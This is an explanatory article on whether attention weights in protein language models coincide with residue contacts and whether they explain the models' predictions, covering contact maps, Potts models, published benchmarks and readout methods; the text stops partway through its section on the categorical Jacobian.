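# Do attention weights in protein language models reveal real residue contacts, and do they explain the model?

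## Residue contacts, attention weights and three separate claims

A protein language model is a neural network that learns from amino-acid sequences to predict missing or next residues. Most are transformers, the architecture also used in text chatbots. As a transformer processes a sequence, it computes attention weights, numbers that set how much information each position takes from every other. Around 2020, researchers found that some of these weights are large for pairs of residues that touch in the folded protein, even though the models had trained only on sequences. Whether the weights reveal real contacts is a separate question from whether they explain the model's predictions.

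### Folding, contacts and hydrogen bonds

A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which 20 kinds are common. Each amino acid in the chain is called a residue. All residues share the same backbone atoms but differ in their side chains, some of which are oily and some electrically charged. Most chains fold up in water. Oily side chains pack together in the interior, and stretches of backbone coil into helices or line up as strands, connected by loops. Folding can bring two residues side by side even if they are a hundred positions apart in the sequence.

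Two residues are in contact when they lie within a set distance in the folded structure, usually 8 Å (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). Researchers usually measure between the residues' Cβ atoms, the carbons where the side chains begin. Glycine has no Cβ, so they use its Cα, the central carbon that every residue has in its backbone. Some studies instead use Cα for every residue, or the nearest pair of atoms, or a wider cutoff. A contact map is a square grid with one row and one column per residue, holding a 1 for each pair in contact and a 0 elsewhere.

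The 8 Å figure is a convention with some physical basis. Morcos, Pagnani and colleagues (2011), in *Direct-coupling analysis of residue co-evolution captures native contacts across many protein families*, plotted the distances between the nearest atoms of the residue pairs that their statistical method had linked most strongly. These distances peaked at 3–5 Å and, more weakly, at 7–8 Å, while distances for pairs in general peaked at 20–25 Å. Morcos and colleagues attributed the nearer peak to hydrogen bonds and pairings within helices and strands, and the farther one to looser contacts, some perhaps with a water molecule in between.

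Consecutive Cα atoms are about 3.8 Å apart, so neighbours in the sequence satisfy the cutoff however the protein folds. Most studies therefore ignore pairs fewer than six positions apart in the sequence and class the rest as short range (6 to 11 positions), medium range (12 to 23) or long range (24 or more). Long-range contacts are the hardest to predict from sequence and the most informative about the overall fold.

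A hydrogen bond is more specific than a contact. It forms when a hydrogen atom attached to one atom, the donor, is also attracted to another, the acceptor, and it depends on the angle between them as well as the distance. *Peptide bonds revisited* surveys 1,024 structures, in which hydrogen bonds between backbone atoms span 2.6 to 3.5 Å from donor to acceptor. Residues that share a hydrogen bond are normally close enough to count as a contact, but residues in contact often share no hydrogen bond. For example, two oily side chains can press against each other with no donor or acceptor between them.

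Large attention weights on contacts do not show that a head identifies hydrogen bonds, because many contacts have none. Ahmad (2022), in *Protein stability [determination] problems*, puts the average number of hydrogen bonds at about 1.1 per residue. Taylor and Sadowski (2011), in *Structural Constraints on the Covariance Matrix Derived from Multiple Aligned Protein Sequences*, counted pairs under 8 Å in protein domains of 100 to 200 residues and fitted the line 3.21N − 95.7, where N is the number of residues. A domain of 150 residues would then have about 386 contacts and 165 hydrogen bonds, so more than half of the contacts would have no hydrogen bond even if every bond joined a different contacting pair. The comparison is rough because Taylor and Sadowski measured between points standing in for the side chains rather than between Cβ atoms.

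### Why touching residues change together

Sequences carry information about contacts because natural selection has acted on many versions of each protein. Suppose residues 10 and 60 touch, and they attract each other because residue 10 is lysine, which is positively charged, and residue 60 is glutamate, which is negatively charged. A mutation that turns residue 10 into glutamate puts two negative charges together and weakens the fold. A later mutation of residue 60 to lysine restores the attraction. Over many generations, damaging combinations tend to disappear, leaving the matched ones.

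A multiple sequence alignment lines up related sequences from different species so that corresponding residues share a column. In an alignment of 1,000 sequences, 480 might have lysine at position 10 and glutamate at position 60, 480 the reverse, 20 lysine at both, and 20 glutamate at both. Lysine and glutamate are then equally common in each column, so if the columns varied independently, each of the four combinations would appear about 250 times. The gap between 480 and 250 reflects coevolution, meaning correlated changes at two positions across related proteins.

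Correlation does not reliably indicate contact, however, because it can also arise indirectly. *Protein 3D Structure Computed from Evolutionary Sequence Variation* (Marks, Colwell and colleagues, 2011) describes the simplest case, in which residue B touches both A and C, so A and C may vary together without being close to each other. A pair-by-pair measure of correlation cannot distinguish the direct links from the indirect one.

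A Potts model tries to. It is a statistical model of a single protein family, and it gives every possible sequence s₁, s₂, …, s_L a probability:

P(s₁, …, s_L) = (1/Z) exp( Σᵢ hᵢ(sᵢ) + Σᵢ<ⱼ eᵢⱼ(sᵢ, sⱼ) )

The term hᵢ gives the residue preferences at position i alone, and Z scales the probabilities so that they sum to one. The coupling eᵢⱼ is a table with an entry for every combination of residues at positions i and j. In the example above, the table for positions 10 and 60 would hold high values for lysine with glutamate and low ones for lysine with lysine. The fit adjusts all the tables at once, so strong A–B and B–C couplings can account for the A–C correlation and leave the values in the A–C table near zero. To predict contacts, researchers reduce each table to one number for its overall strength and rank the pairs of positions.

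This works well when the family is large. Morcos and colleagues tested 131 protein domain families, each with more than 1,000 sufficiently different sequences. Of the 20 strongest pairs per family, 84% on average were true contacts. For one bacterial family, 19 of 20 were contacts, compared with 13 of 20 for a simple correlation measure. The method needs a lot of data because a family 100 residues long has 4,950 pairs of positions. With 21 symbols (20 amino acids and a gap), each pair has a table of 441 entries, which makes more than two million entries in all.

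Some of the misses are real contacts between copies of a protein. In one protein that assembles into a ring of seven copies, three of the top 20 pairs lay more than 10 Å apart within a single copy but within 5 Å across the boundary between neighbouring copies. All three pairs had coevolved and were in contact, but they count as errors when checked against a contact map of the single chain.

### Masked-residue training

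A protein language model starts from a different kind of data. Its training set is a large collection of sequences from many families, with no alignment. The training procedure hides some of the residues in a sequence, the model outputs a probability for each of the 20 amino acids at each hidden position, and the procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make the true residues more probable. For one sequence, the quantity to maximise is

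Σ log p(xᵢ | all residues left visible), summed over the hidden positions i.

The usual way of fitting a Potts model has nearly the same form, as Rao, Meier and colleagues, in *Transformer Protein Language Models Are Unsupervised Structure Learners*, point out. It predicts one position at a time from the rest of the sequence. The Potts model does this for one aligned family with parameters of its own, whereas the language model uses a single set of parameters for every protein. (Some protein language models predict the next residue instead of hidden ones, but most of the evidence on contacts concerns the masked kind.)

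This objective does not include structure, but contacts can help a model meet it. If residue 10 in the imaginary family is hidden and no other residue is visible, lysine and glutamate are equally good guesses. If residue 60 is visible and is glutamate, lysine is right 480 times out of 500. In *BERTology Meets Biology*, Vig, Madani and colleagues (2020) suggest that attention may line up with contacts because the residues that touch a hidden position are useful context for filling it in. This is a conjecture about why training produced the pattern, and the pattern alone does not confirm it.

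### How attention weights arise

Inside a transformer each residue has a vector, a list of numbers that the model updates step by step. An attention head turns every residue's vector into three new ones by multiplying it with learned matrices: a query, a key and a value. Stacking these vectors as the rows of matrices Q, K and V, the head computes

softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

where d is the length of a query or key vector. The product QKᵀ holds a score for every ordered pair of residues, and dividing by √d keeps the scores in a moderate range. Softmax then works along each row, raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the row's total, so the results are all positive and sum to one. Those results are the attention weights.

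For example, in a chain of four residues, a head with d = 4 (so √d = 2) might produce the following row for residue 1.

| | Residue 1 | Residue 2 | Residue 3 | Residue 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query of residue 1 times key | 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Divided by 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Exponential | 2.72 | 1.00 | 2.72 | 20.09 |
| Attention weight | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.76 |

The exponentials add up to 26.52, and dividing each by that total gives the last line. The head's output for residue 1 mixes the value vectors in these proportions, with 0.10 of the first, 0.04 of the second, 0.10 of the third and 0.76 of the fourth. If residues 1 and 4 touch in the folded protein, this row's largest weight is on a contact. Contact has no direction, but the weight from residue 4 to residue 1 is in another row and may be quite different. Methods that compare attention with contacts usually combine the weights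 from both directions first, and many then apply the average product correction, which subtracts the value expected from a pair's row and column averages.

A layer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, then combines their outputs and processes the result further before passing it to the next layer. ESM-1b, a much-studied model with 650 million parameters, has 33 layers of 20 heads, so it produces 660 attention maps for every protein. For a chain of 150 residues, those maps contain nearly 15 million weights. Only some of the maps resemble the contact map.

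### Scoring a predicted map

A readout is a procedure that turns a model's internal values or outputs into a contact map by giving each pair of residues a score. The usual test is precision at L/2, the fraction of the L/2 highest-scoring pairs that are true contacts, where L is the number of residues in the protein.

In a hypothetical protein of 40 residues, 17 of the 136 pairs at least 24 positions apart are contacts. The test takes the 20 top-ranked pairs, and if 13 are contacts, the precision is 13/20, or 0.65. Picking pairs at random would give 0.125 on average. A perfect ranking would reach only 0.85 because there are 17 contacts to find, so the maximum precision varies from protein to protein.

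Scores from different studies are often not comparable. *Protein contacts are already in the attention* (Thorstenson, 2026) reports a precision of 0.73 for the categorical Jacobian, a readout that substitutes each residue in turn and records how predictions elsewhere change. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2024, had reported about 0.80 with the same model on the benchmark from which Thorstenson drew 200 proteins. But they counted two residues as in contact if their Cα atoms were within 10 Å and scored the top L pairs, while Thorstenson used 8 Å between Cβ atoms and scored the top L/2 long-range pairs.

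### Three claims

Discussions of attention in protein models often run together three claims:

1. Some attention weights coincide with contacts.
2. A readout can recover a contact map from attention.
3. Attention shows why the model gave its output.

Vig and colleagues are the main source for the claim that large attention weights coincide with contacts. In the best-aligned head of one model, 63% of the large weights joined residues in contact, compared with 1.3% of all residue pairs in the data. This is strong evidence of overlap, but it does not establish that attention contains a usable contact map. They counted a weight as large if it exceeded 0.3, and since each row sums to one, at most three weights in a row can be large. According to Taylor and Sadowski's fit, the average residue in a 150-residue domain has about five contacts. A head could score very well on this measure and still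 miss most of the contacts in the protein.

The claim that a contact map can be recovered from attention needs separate evidence, which Rao and colleagues supplied. They fitted a simple regression to the attention maps of ESM-1b, using the known structures of 20 proteins, and reached a long-range precision at L/2 of 53.3% on 14,842 others. Gremlin, an established Potts-model method, reached 52.2% with its best alignments. Thorstenson gets good maps just by averaging a few well-chosen heads. Batra and Keluskar (2026), in *Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling*, accept that the maps are accurate but dispute the usual inference that the model must have learned coevolution. When they swapped the letters that stand for amino acids, using the same swaps throughout a protein family, the Potts contacts stayed the same but the language models' contact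 predictions collapsed.

The claim that attention weights explain the model is the most contested of the three, and Vig and colleagues explicitly decline to make it, calling their analyses "purely associative". They cite a debate that began with text models. Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that attention weights do not explain a model's output, and Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that the tests behind that conclusion did not rule out attention as an explanation. An explanation in this sense must be faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model produced its output. A match between attention weights and known biology makes an explanation plausible but does not show that it is faithful.

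An attention head can produce a precise contact map without affecting the model's prediction. The head's attention weights are computed from its queries and keys, so setting all its value vectors to zero would change neither the weights nor the map drawn from them. The head would then contribute nothing to the prediction. Testing whether the model uses the head therefore requires altering it and checking whether the output changes.

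## The case that individual attention heads point at contacts

In 2020, Vig and colleagues at Salesforce Research released *BERTology Meets Biology*, whose title refers to the study of BERT, a text transformer whose design several protein models copy. They concluded that attention "captures the folding structure of proteins", because some heads link residues that are far apart in the sequence but close in space. They called the presence of a head that identifies contacts "surprising" because the models had trained on sequences alone.

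### The share of large weights on contacts

Their measure takes one attention head at a time. It gathers every weight above a threshold θ, from all the proteins in the test set, and gives the fraction of those weights that join residues in contact:

share on contacts = Σ f(i, j) · 1[αᵢⱼ > θ] / Σ 1[αᵢⱼ > θ]

Here αᵢⱼ is the attention weight from residue i to residue j, and 1[αᵢⱼ > θ] equals 1 if that weight exceeds the threshold θ, set to 0.3, and 0 otherwise. The function f(i, j) equals 1 if the two residues are in contact (within 8 Å and at least six positions apart). Both sums run over every ordered pair of residues in every protein.

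Suppose a ten-residue protein has three contacts (1–10, 2–9 and 3–9), and a head produces the following weights, with all others below 0.2.

| From residue | To residue | Weight | In contact? | Above 0.3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 0.71 | No | Yes |
| 1 | 10 | 0.62 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 9 | 0.45 | Yes | Yes |
| 7 | 1 | 0.40 | No | Yes |
| 9 | 2 | 0.35 | Yes | Yes |
| 10 | 1 | 0.28 | Yes | No |
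| 9 | 3 | 0.25 | Yes | No |

Five weights exceed the threshold and three of them are on contacts, so the head scores 60%. Picking ordered pairs at random would give 6 out of 90, or about 7%. The weight from residue 4 to residue 5 lowers the score because the six-position rule does not count neighbours in the chain as contacts. The score is not affected by the contact between residues 3 and 9, which has no weight above the threshold in either direction.

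The rule keeps a head from scoring well just by attending to a fixed relative position. In their conference slides, Vig and colleagues show one head that attends to the previous residue and another that attends to the residue five places ahead.

### The best heads of five models

Vig and colleagues applied the measure to five pretrained models. TapeBert, the smallest, comes from the TAPE benchmark suite, and the other four come from the ProtTrans project.

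| Model | Heads | Parameters | Training sequences | Best head's share on contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TapeBert | 144 | 94 million | 31 million | 44.7% |
| ProtAlbert | 768 | 224 million | 216 million | 55.7% |
| ProtBert | 480 | 420 million | 216 million | 58.5% |
| ProtBert-BFD | 480 | 420 million | 2.1 billion | 63.2% |
| ProtXLNet | 480 | 409 million | 216 million | 44.5% |

The test set was a random sample of 5,000 proteins with known structures, containing just over a million residues. The language models had probably trained on many of these sequences or close relatives of them. Contacts made up 1.3% of residue pairs, and the best heads picked them 34 to 49 times as often as random selection would. ProtBert-BFD has the same architecture as ProtBert but trained on about ten times as many sequences, and it scored nearly five points higher. ProtXLNet had as much data as ProtBert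 but a different training objective, and it scored 14 points lower. Both the data and the objective seem to matter, though one comparison of each kind is weak evidence.

Each figure is the best of 144 to 768 heads, so luck must account for some of it, but it cannot account for much. Vig and colleagues left out heads with fewer than 100 large weights. If a model had 480 heads with exactly 100 large weights each, all scattered at random, the best head would typically score about 6%, based on the binomial distribution. Vig and colleagues also ran a significance test on the top ten heads of every model, corrected for the number of heads, and found p < 0.00001 for all of them.

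The researchers also wanted a baseline model. They first tried a model with random parameters and a model trained on shuffled sequences, but neither produced an attention weight above 0.3 on any protein in the set. Large weights therefore appear only after training on real proteins, and these two models left nothing to score. The researchers instead shuffled the weights within each row of the attention maps of the models trained on real proteins. A row of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.0 might become 0.2, 0.0, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. This keeps the number and size of the large weights but randomises their positions, which should lower a head's score to roughly the background rate.

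Beating that baseline shows that the large weights fall on particular pairs of residues, but some of those pairs could be easy to guess. Oily residues gather in the interior of a protein, for example, so a head that linked oily residues to one another would also do better than shuffled weights. This might lift a head somewhat above 1.3%, but it seems unlikely to lift one to 63%.

### Head 12-4

TapeBert's best head is head 12-4, the fourth in its twelfth and last layer. Vig and colleagues illustrate it on a TIM barrel, a fold in which eight strands form a closed ring with helices packed around the outside. A helix separates neighboring strands in the sequence, so many contacts join residues dozens of positions apart. In the illustration, lines representing the head's attention weights connect such residues across the structure.

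This TIM barrel is a designed protein, so its residues have no evolutionary history of their own. But TIM barrels are common in nature, and the model had presumably trained on many. The drawing is an illustration, not a test, because the team chose the head for its agreement with contact maps.

A better test is whether larger attention weights fall on contacts more often. *(Re)Discovering Protein Structure and Function Through Language Modeling* (Vig, Madani and colleagues, 2020), a workshop version of the study, reports that 28% of head 12-4's attention fell on contacts at a threshold of 0.1, while no other TapeBert head exceeded 7%. When the threshold was raised to 0.9, head 12-4's share rose to 76%. The same head can therefore score 28%, 44.7% or 76%, depending mostly on the threshold, so a percentage means little unless the threshold is given with it.

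In the workshop paper, Vig and colleagues also sorted all residue pairs into bins by their weight in head 12-4 and calculated the fraction in contact in each bin. The correlation between weight and fraction was 0.97, which they took to mean that the weight is a well-calibrated estimate of the probability of contact. But a high correlation only shows that the points lie close to a straight line, while good calibration requires the weight to equal the probability. If it did, at least 90% of the pairs with weights above 0.9 would be in contact, but only 76% were. The weights therefore rank pairs well, but the largest ones overestimate the probability of contact.

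### Large weights that fall elsewhere

Even in the best head of ProtBert-BFD, 37% of the large weights join residues that are not in contact. In head 12-4, more than half do. Vig and colleagues acknowledge this, but suggest that the model may have learned a subtler notion of how amino acids interact than an 8 Å cutoff captures, and that researchers might use it to make discoveries.

That could be true of some pairs, but the analysis does not distinguish an unknown interaction from a mistake. Some of the pairs may simply be 9 Å apart, just outside the cutoff, and others may touch across the boundary between two copies of the protein. Some must be close neighbours in the chain. A breakdown of the misses by distance would help tell these cases apart, but the single percentage does not provide one.

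### Binding sites and depth

The same measure works for properties of single residues, with f(i, j) set to 1 when residue j has the property. Vig and colleagues applied it to binding sites, the places where a protein attaches to other molecules, which made up 4.8% of residues in their data. In the workshop paper, 34% of the attention from TapeBert's head 7-1 went to binding sites, or 44% when only weights above 0.9 counted. This head's attention spanned an average distance of 124 positions. In their example, an enzyme that HIV needs to replicate, most of the head's attention goes to residue 27, a glycine in the site where inhibitor drugs bind.

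The binding-site result is weaker evidence than the contact result, because a binding site depends only on the residue that receives the attention, while a contact depends on both residues in a pair. A head could score well by concentrating on amino acids that are common in binding sites, and many heads do concentrate on particular amino acids. In TapeBert, 98.3% of one head's large weights fall on proline, which makes up only 4.6% of residues. For 16 of the 20 amino acids, at least one head puts more than a quarter of its large weights on that amino acid.

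Vig and colleagues tested whether these preferences reflect more than the identity of each amino acid. For each pair of amino acids, they measured how similarly attention to the two is distributed across heads, then compared that similarity with the pair's score in BLOSUM62, a standard table of how readily one amino acid replaces another in evolution. The correlation was 0.73 in TapeBert and between 0.60 and 0.75 in the other four models. With shuffled weights, it was close to zero in every model except ProtXLNet, where it was 0.21. Amino acids that can replace each other therefore tend to receive attention from the same heads. This makes it less likely that the heads' preferences are arbitrary, though it does not show that head 7-1 detects binding sites as such.

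Attention to contacts and binding sites was concentrated in TapeBert's deeper layers, while attention to helices, strands and turns, which are local features of the chain, was spread fairly evenly across layers. To see whether the residues' vectors showed a similar pattern, the team trained a linear classifier on the output of each layer. Accuracy on helices, strands and turns improved mainly in the first five layers, but accuracy on contacts and binding sites kept improving in deeper layers.

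The exception was the last layer, where the contact classifier got worse. Vig and colleagues suggest that the final vectors serve only to predict individual residues, so information about pairs is no longer very useful there. Head 12-4 is also in this layer, but its weights are computed from the vectors that enter the layer, so the two results are compatible.

### Higher scores from larger models

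The highest figures for single heads come from a study mainly about RNA, *Predicting RNA Structure Utilizing Attention from Pretrained Language Models* (Papazoglou, Chatzigoulas and colleagues, 2025). The study first checked its method on 15,008 proteins, using three protein models of about 3 billion parameters. In the best head of ESM2-3B, a successor to ESM-1b, 95.8% of the large attention weights fell on contacts. The best heads in two versions of ProtT5, which has a different transformer design, reached 93.1% and 87.7%.

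These results confirm that the pattern extends beyond the models Vig and colleagues chose, but better models don't explain all of the rise from 63.2% to 95.8%. Papazoglou and colleagues counted residues as in contact up to 9.5 Å apart. A sphere of that radius has about 1.7 times the volume of one with a radius of 8 Å, so more pairs qualify. They chose 9.5 Å after computing the measure at 8, 9.5 and 12 Å, so they knew how the choice affected the scores.

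They also kept the threshold of 0.3 but added up the weights above it instead of counting them. In the ten-residue example, this gives 1.42 out of 2.53, or 56%, rather than 60%. In a head like 12-4, where the largest weights are the most reliable, adding up the weights would raise the score.

In the RNA models, attention heads could score fairly well while containing very little information about the fold. Few weights exceeded the 0.3 threshold, so Papazoglou and colleagues removed it and added up all the weights. The best heads in RNA-FM and RiNALMo then scored 55% and 69.1% on contacts in the three-dimensional structure. But when the team compared these heads' attention maps for one RNA molecule with its contact map, they saw no match.

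They then trained classifiers to predict contacts from the attention of all the heads together, and graded them by F1, a score that penalises both false and missed contacts. The best result was 0.56, which they describe as close to random. The same approach on ESM2-3B reached 0.81 after training on just 20 proteins. The share of attention on contacts did not predict this difference, since 69.1% is higher than the share for the best head in any of the five models Vig and colleagues studied.

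### Contacts that the measure ignores

A high-scoring head can still miss most contacts. Suppose a protein of 200 residues has 260 contacts, which is 1.3% of its 19,900 pairs, and a head gives it 40 weights above 0.3, 38 of them on contacts. The head's score is 38/40, or 95%. But the weights from i to j and from j to i concern the same contact. If 16 contacts have large weights in both directions and 6 have one in a single direction, the 38 weights cover only 22 contacts. The head has missed the other 238, or 92%. All 22 could lie between one pair of strands, in which case the large weights would not show how the rest of the chain folds.

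A test that fixes the number of predicted pairs would reveal the problem. Precision at L/2 would score the head's 100 highest-weighted pairs. Of these, 24 have large weights, and 22 of those are contacts. If the smaller weights were no better than chance, the other 76 pairs would add about one more contact, for a precision of 0.23.

Real heads do better than this imaginary one. Thorstenson ranked long-range pairs by the best single head of ESM-2-3B. Precision at L/2 was 0.722 on a standard benchmark, but only 0.347 on 29 proteins screened to exclude sequences similar to the training data. For ProtT5 the figures were 0.644 and 0.354. All four are well below 95.8% and 93.1%, partly because each head is now scored on its top L/2 pairs, all of them long-range, under a stricter cutoff.

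The best head's score of 95.8% also describes only one of the 1,440 heads in ESM2-3B. Other heads may capture contacts that this one misses, duplicate it, or have nothing to do with structure. According to earlier work that Thorstenson cites, 6 of the 480 heads in ProtBert-BFD carry most of the information about contacts, so recovering a full map means finding the right few heads and combining them.

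## How a contact map is extracted from a trained model

ESM-1b produces 660 attention maps for every protein, and a readout combines them into one contact map. Rao and colleagues (ICLR 2021) make each map symmetric, correct it for background, and then add the maps together with a different weight for each head. Later researchers simplified the sum, or bypassed attention and measured how the model's predictions change in response to mutations.

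### Symmetry and background

The first step combines the weights from both directions. The second, the average product correction (APC), subtracts the expected score:

corrected score = Fᵢⱼ − (Fᵢ × Fⱼ) / F

Here Fᵢⱼ is the symmetric score for residues i and j, Fᵢ and Fⱼ are the sums of their rows, and F is the sum of the whole map. Researchers devised the correction for alignments, where highly variable positions and shared ancestry raise the scores of whole rows and columns. Attention maps can have a similar problem, because some residues receive high attention from all over the chain. In this made-up map of four residues, half of every residue's attention goes to residue 4.

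| | To residue 1 | To residue 2 | To residue 3 | To residue 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From residue 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| From residue 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| From residue 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| From residue 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Averaging the two directions gives this symmetric map, which sums to 4.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
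| 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The expected score for residues 3 and 4 is 0.9 × 1.5 / 4, or about 0.34. Doing the same for every pair changes the ranking.

| Pair | Score | Expected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 3–4 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| 1–4 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| 2–4 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
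| 1–3 | 0.10 | 0.18 | −0.08 |
| 2–3 | 0.10 | 0.18 | −0.08 |

Residues 3 and 4 had the highest score at first, but mostly because residue 4 has high scores with every other residue. Residues 1 and 2 now rank above them because their score is nearly twice the value expected from their rows.

The correction may matter much less on real attention maps. When Thorstenson left it out with the 650-million-parameter version of ESM-2, the best single head's precision at L/2 fell only from 0.678 to 0.676, and the precision of an average of ten heads stayed at 0.762.

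### Weighting the heads

To combine the corrected maps, Rao and colleagues used a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the 660 values for a pair into a probability of contact:

p(i, j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β₀ − Σₕ βₕ aₕ(i, j)))

The value aₕ(i, j) is the corrected score in head h, and βₕ is that head's weight in the sum. With the constant β₀, this makes 661 numbers, which are the same for every pair in every protein. To set them, the team took 20 proteins with known structures, labelled every pair at least six positions apart as a contact or a non-contact, and maximised

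Σ log p(correct label) − (1/λ) Σₕ |βₕ|

The second term is an L1 penalty, which pushes the weights of heads that add little to exactly zero. The team chose λ = 0.15 after trying a range of values on another 20 proteins, and the final fit kept 102 of the 660 heads. The language model's own parameters did not change.

The regression weights can be negative, so high attention from a head can count as evidence against a contact. When Rao and colleagues fitted separate regressions for contacts at four ranges of distance along the chain, one head had a large positive weight for contacts three to five positions apart and a large negative one for long-range contacts. Another 104 heads had a non-zero weight at only one of the four ranges. Vig and colleagues measured the share of a head's large attention weights that fall on contacts. This measure would not detect a head that is informative because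 it avoids contacts.

### Accuracy on 14,842 proteins

Rao and colleagues tested the readout on 14,842 other proteins and compared it with Gremlin, a Potts-model method. These are the results for long-range contacts.

| Method | Precision at L | Precision at L/2 |
|---|---|---|
| ESM-1b | 41.1% | 53.3% |
| Gremlin, best alignments | 39.3% | 52.2% |
| ProtBert-BFD | 34.1% | 45.0% |
| Gremlin, alignments from ESM-1b's training data | 31.3% | 43.1% |
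| ESM-1, 12 layers | 23.7% | 30.5% |
| TAPE | 11.2% | 14.0% |

ESM-1b leads Gremlin by about ten points when both use the same sequences, but by only one or two when Gremlin gets larger alignments that include sequences from environmental DNA. Against these larger alignments, ESM-1b does better on 55% of the proteins. Its advantage is clearest where Gremlin has fewer than 1,000 related sequences, as one would expect if the language model can apply what it learned from one protein family to another.

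TAPE's low score is surprising because TAPE is the model Vig and colleagues called TapeBert, whose head 12-4 had 44.7% of its large weights on contacts. Even with all 144 heads available, the regression gets only 14.0% of its top L/2 long-range pairs right. It does no better at short range (12.3%) or medium range (12.6%). The few pairs to which head 12-4 gives large weights are often contacts, but apparently neither it nor the other heads contain much information about the rest of the map.

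Rao and colleagues also measured how far each wrong prediction was from the nearest true contact on the map, adding the row and column differences. If the model predicts a contact between residues 10 and 60, and the nearest true contact is between 11 and 62, the prediction is three steps off. Most false contacts were no more than four steps from a true one, so many may be pairs just outside the 8 Å cutoff. But 83.8% of proteins had at least one contact predicted with a probability of at least 0.5 that was more than four steps from any true contact. In one protein that pairs up with a copy of itself, such predictions matched contacts between the two copies.

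Rao and colleagues describe the regression's probabilities as close to the true frequencies of contact, with a mean squared error of 0.014 across 20 bins. The square root of that error is about 0.12, so the predicted probability typically differs from the true frequency by about 12 percentage points.

### Whether the regression supplies the contacts

Because the regression was trained on known structures, it might have learned about contacts from them instead of finding contacts already present in the attention maps. Rao and colleagues tested this by training it on fewer and fewer structures.

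| Variant of the ESM-1b readout | Precision at L | Precision at L/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Regression fitted on 20 proteins | 41.1% | 53.3% |
| Regression fitted on 10 proteins | 40.8% | 52.9% |
| Regression fitted on one protein | 39.2% | 50.6% |
| Regression fitted on Gremlin's predictions, no structures | 39.9% | 51.3% |
| Plain average of the top ten heads | 38.5% | 49.4% |
| Plain average of the top five heads | 35.0% | 45.2% |
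| Best single head | 29.3% | 38.1% |

Fitting on a single protein can be enough to match Gremlin's 39.3%, because one protein supplies many labelled examples. A protein of 200 residues has 18,915 pairs at least six positions apart, and each pair is an example. The result also depends on which protein is used. When Rao and colleagues repeated the fit with 100 different proteins, one at a time, precision at L averaged 35.6% with a standard deviation of 8.9 points. With 20 proteins per fit, the standard deviation fell to 0.3 points.

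The single-head result is stronger evidence that the contacts come from the attention maps. The team uses the regression only to choose one of 660 maps and discards its weights, so the regression cannot add contacts that the map lacks. After only symmetrising and APC, that map gets 29.3% of its top L pairs right, close to the 31.3% that Gremlin achieves from the same sequence data.

In another variant, the labels came from Gremlin instead of from structures. The team marked Gremlin's L strongest couplings in each of 20 alignments as contacts and all other pairs as non-contacts. The resulting regression reached 39.9%, slightly above Gremlin itself, although some of its training labels must have been wrong. The heads evidently contain a signal consistent enough for the regression to find from imperfect labels.

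Comparisons between models support the same conclusion. TAPE and the 12-layer ESM-1 both have 144 heads, so the regression has the same number of inputs in each, yet its precision is 11.2% with TAPE and 23.7% with ESM-1. The labels came from the same 20 proteins in both cases, so they cannot explain the difference. Precision also rose roughly in a straight line as perplexity (a measure of the model's uncertainty about hidden residues) fell during pretraining. At equal perplexity, the 12-layer and 34-layer versions of ESM-1 had the same precision.

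Rao and colleagues also tried an older method, which predicts contacts by multiplying the residues' last-layer vectors by two learned matrices with about 1.3 million entries in total. They tested it on 15 difficult proteins from CASP13, a structure-prediction contest. After training on the same 20 structures, this classifier reached a precision at L of 11.2%, compared with 13.6% for the best single attention head and 18.6% for the regression. Training the classifier on 14,257 structures raised its precision to 20.1%. Twenty structures were therefore enough for the regression to find contacts in the attention maps, but far too few to teach the larger classifier about contacts.

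These results strongly suggest that the model learns the contacts during pretraining. The regression helps more by identifying which heads to use than by weighting them, since its fitted weights add 2.6 points at L over a plain average of ten heads.

### Adding an alignment

ESM-1b processes one sequence at a time, but related sequences can still improve its contact predictions. Rao and colleagues ran 64 sequences from the same family through the model separately, aligned the resulting contact maps and averaged them. This raised precision at L from 41.1% to 42.6%.

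The MSA Transformer, which followed in 2021, takes a multiple sequence alignment as its input. Some of its heads attend down the columns, comparing the residues that different sequences have at the same position. The others attend along the rows, and here all M sequences in the alignment share one map per head:

shared map = softmax( Σₘ QₘKₘᵀ / √(Md) )

The head adds up the query–key scores from every sequence before it applies softmax. Related proteins have similar folds, so a pair of residues that touches in one usually touches in the others, and a shared map combines evidence from all the sequences. The same kind of regression then turns the row attention maps into a contact map.

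In the ESM software's table of results, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, the MSA Transformer has a long-range precision at L of 57.4%, compared with 41.1% for ESM-1b and 39.3% for Gremlin. The comparison with ESM-1b is not a like-for-like test of readouts, because the MSA Transformer is given an alignment that shows directly which positions vary together, whereas ESM-1b must have stored any such information in its parameters during training. The MSA Transformer's higher precision is therefore weak evidence of how much a single-sequence model has learned.

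### The categorical Jacobian

Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024), in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, wanted to extract contacts without using known structures. Their method, the categorical Jacobian, measures how the model's output changes when one residue is substituted for another, and doesn't use attention weights. Mukherjee, in *categorical jacobians*, explains that a large change at another position suggests that the two residues often occurred together in the training data, as residues in contact tend to.

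The method substitutes each of the 20 amino acids at each position in turn and records

J(i, a, j, b) = (logit of b at position j after placing a at position i) − (logit of b at position j in the original sequence)

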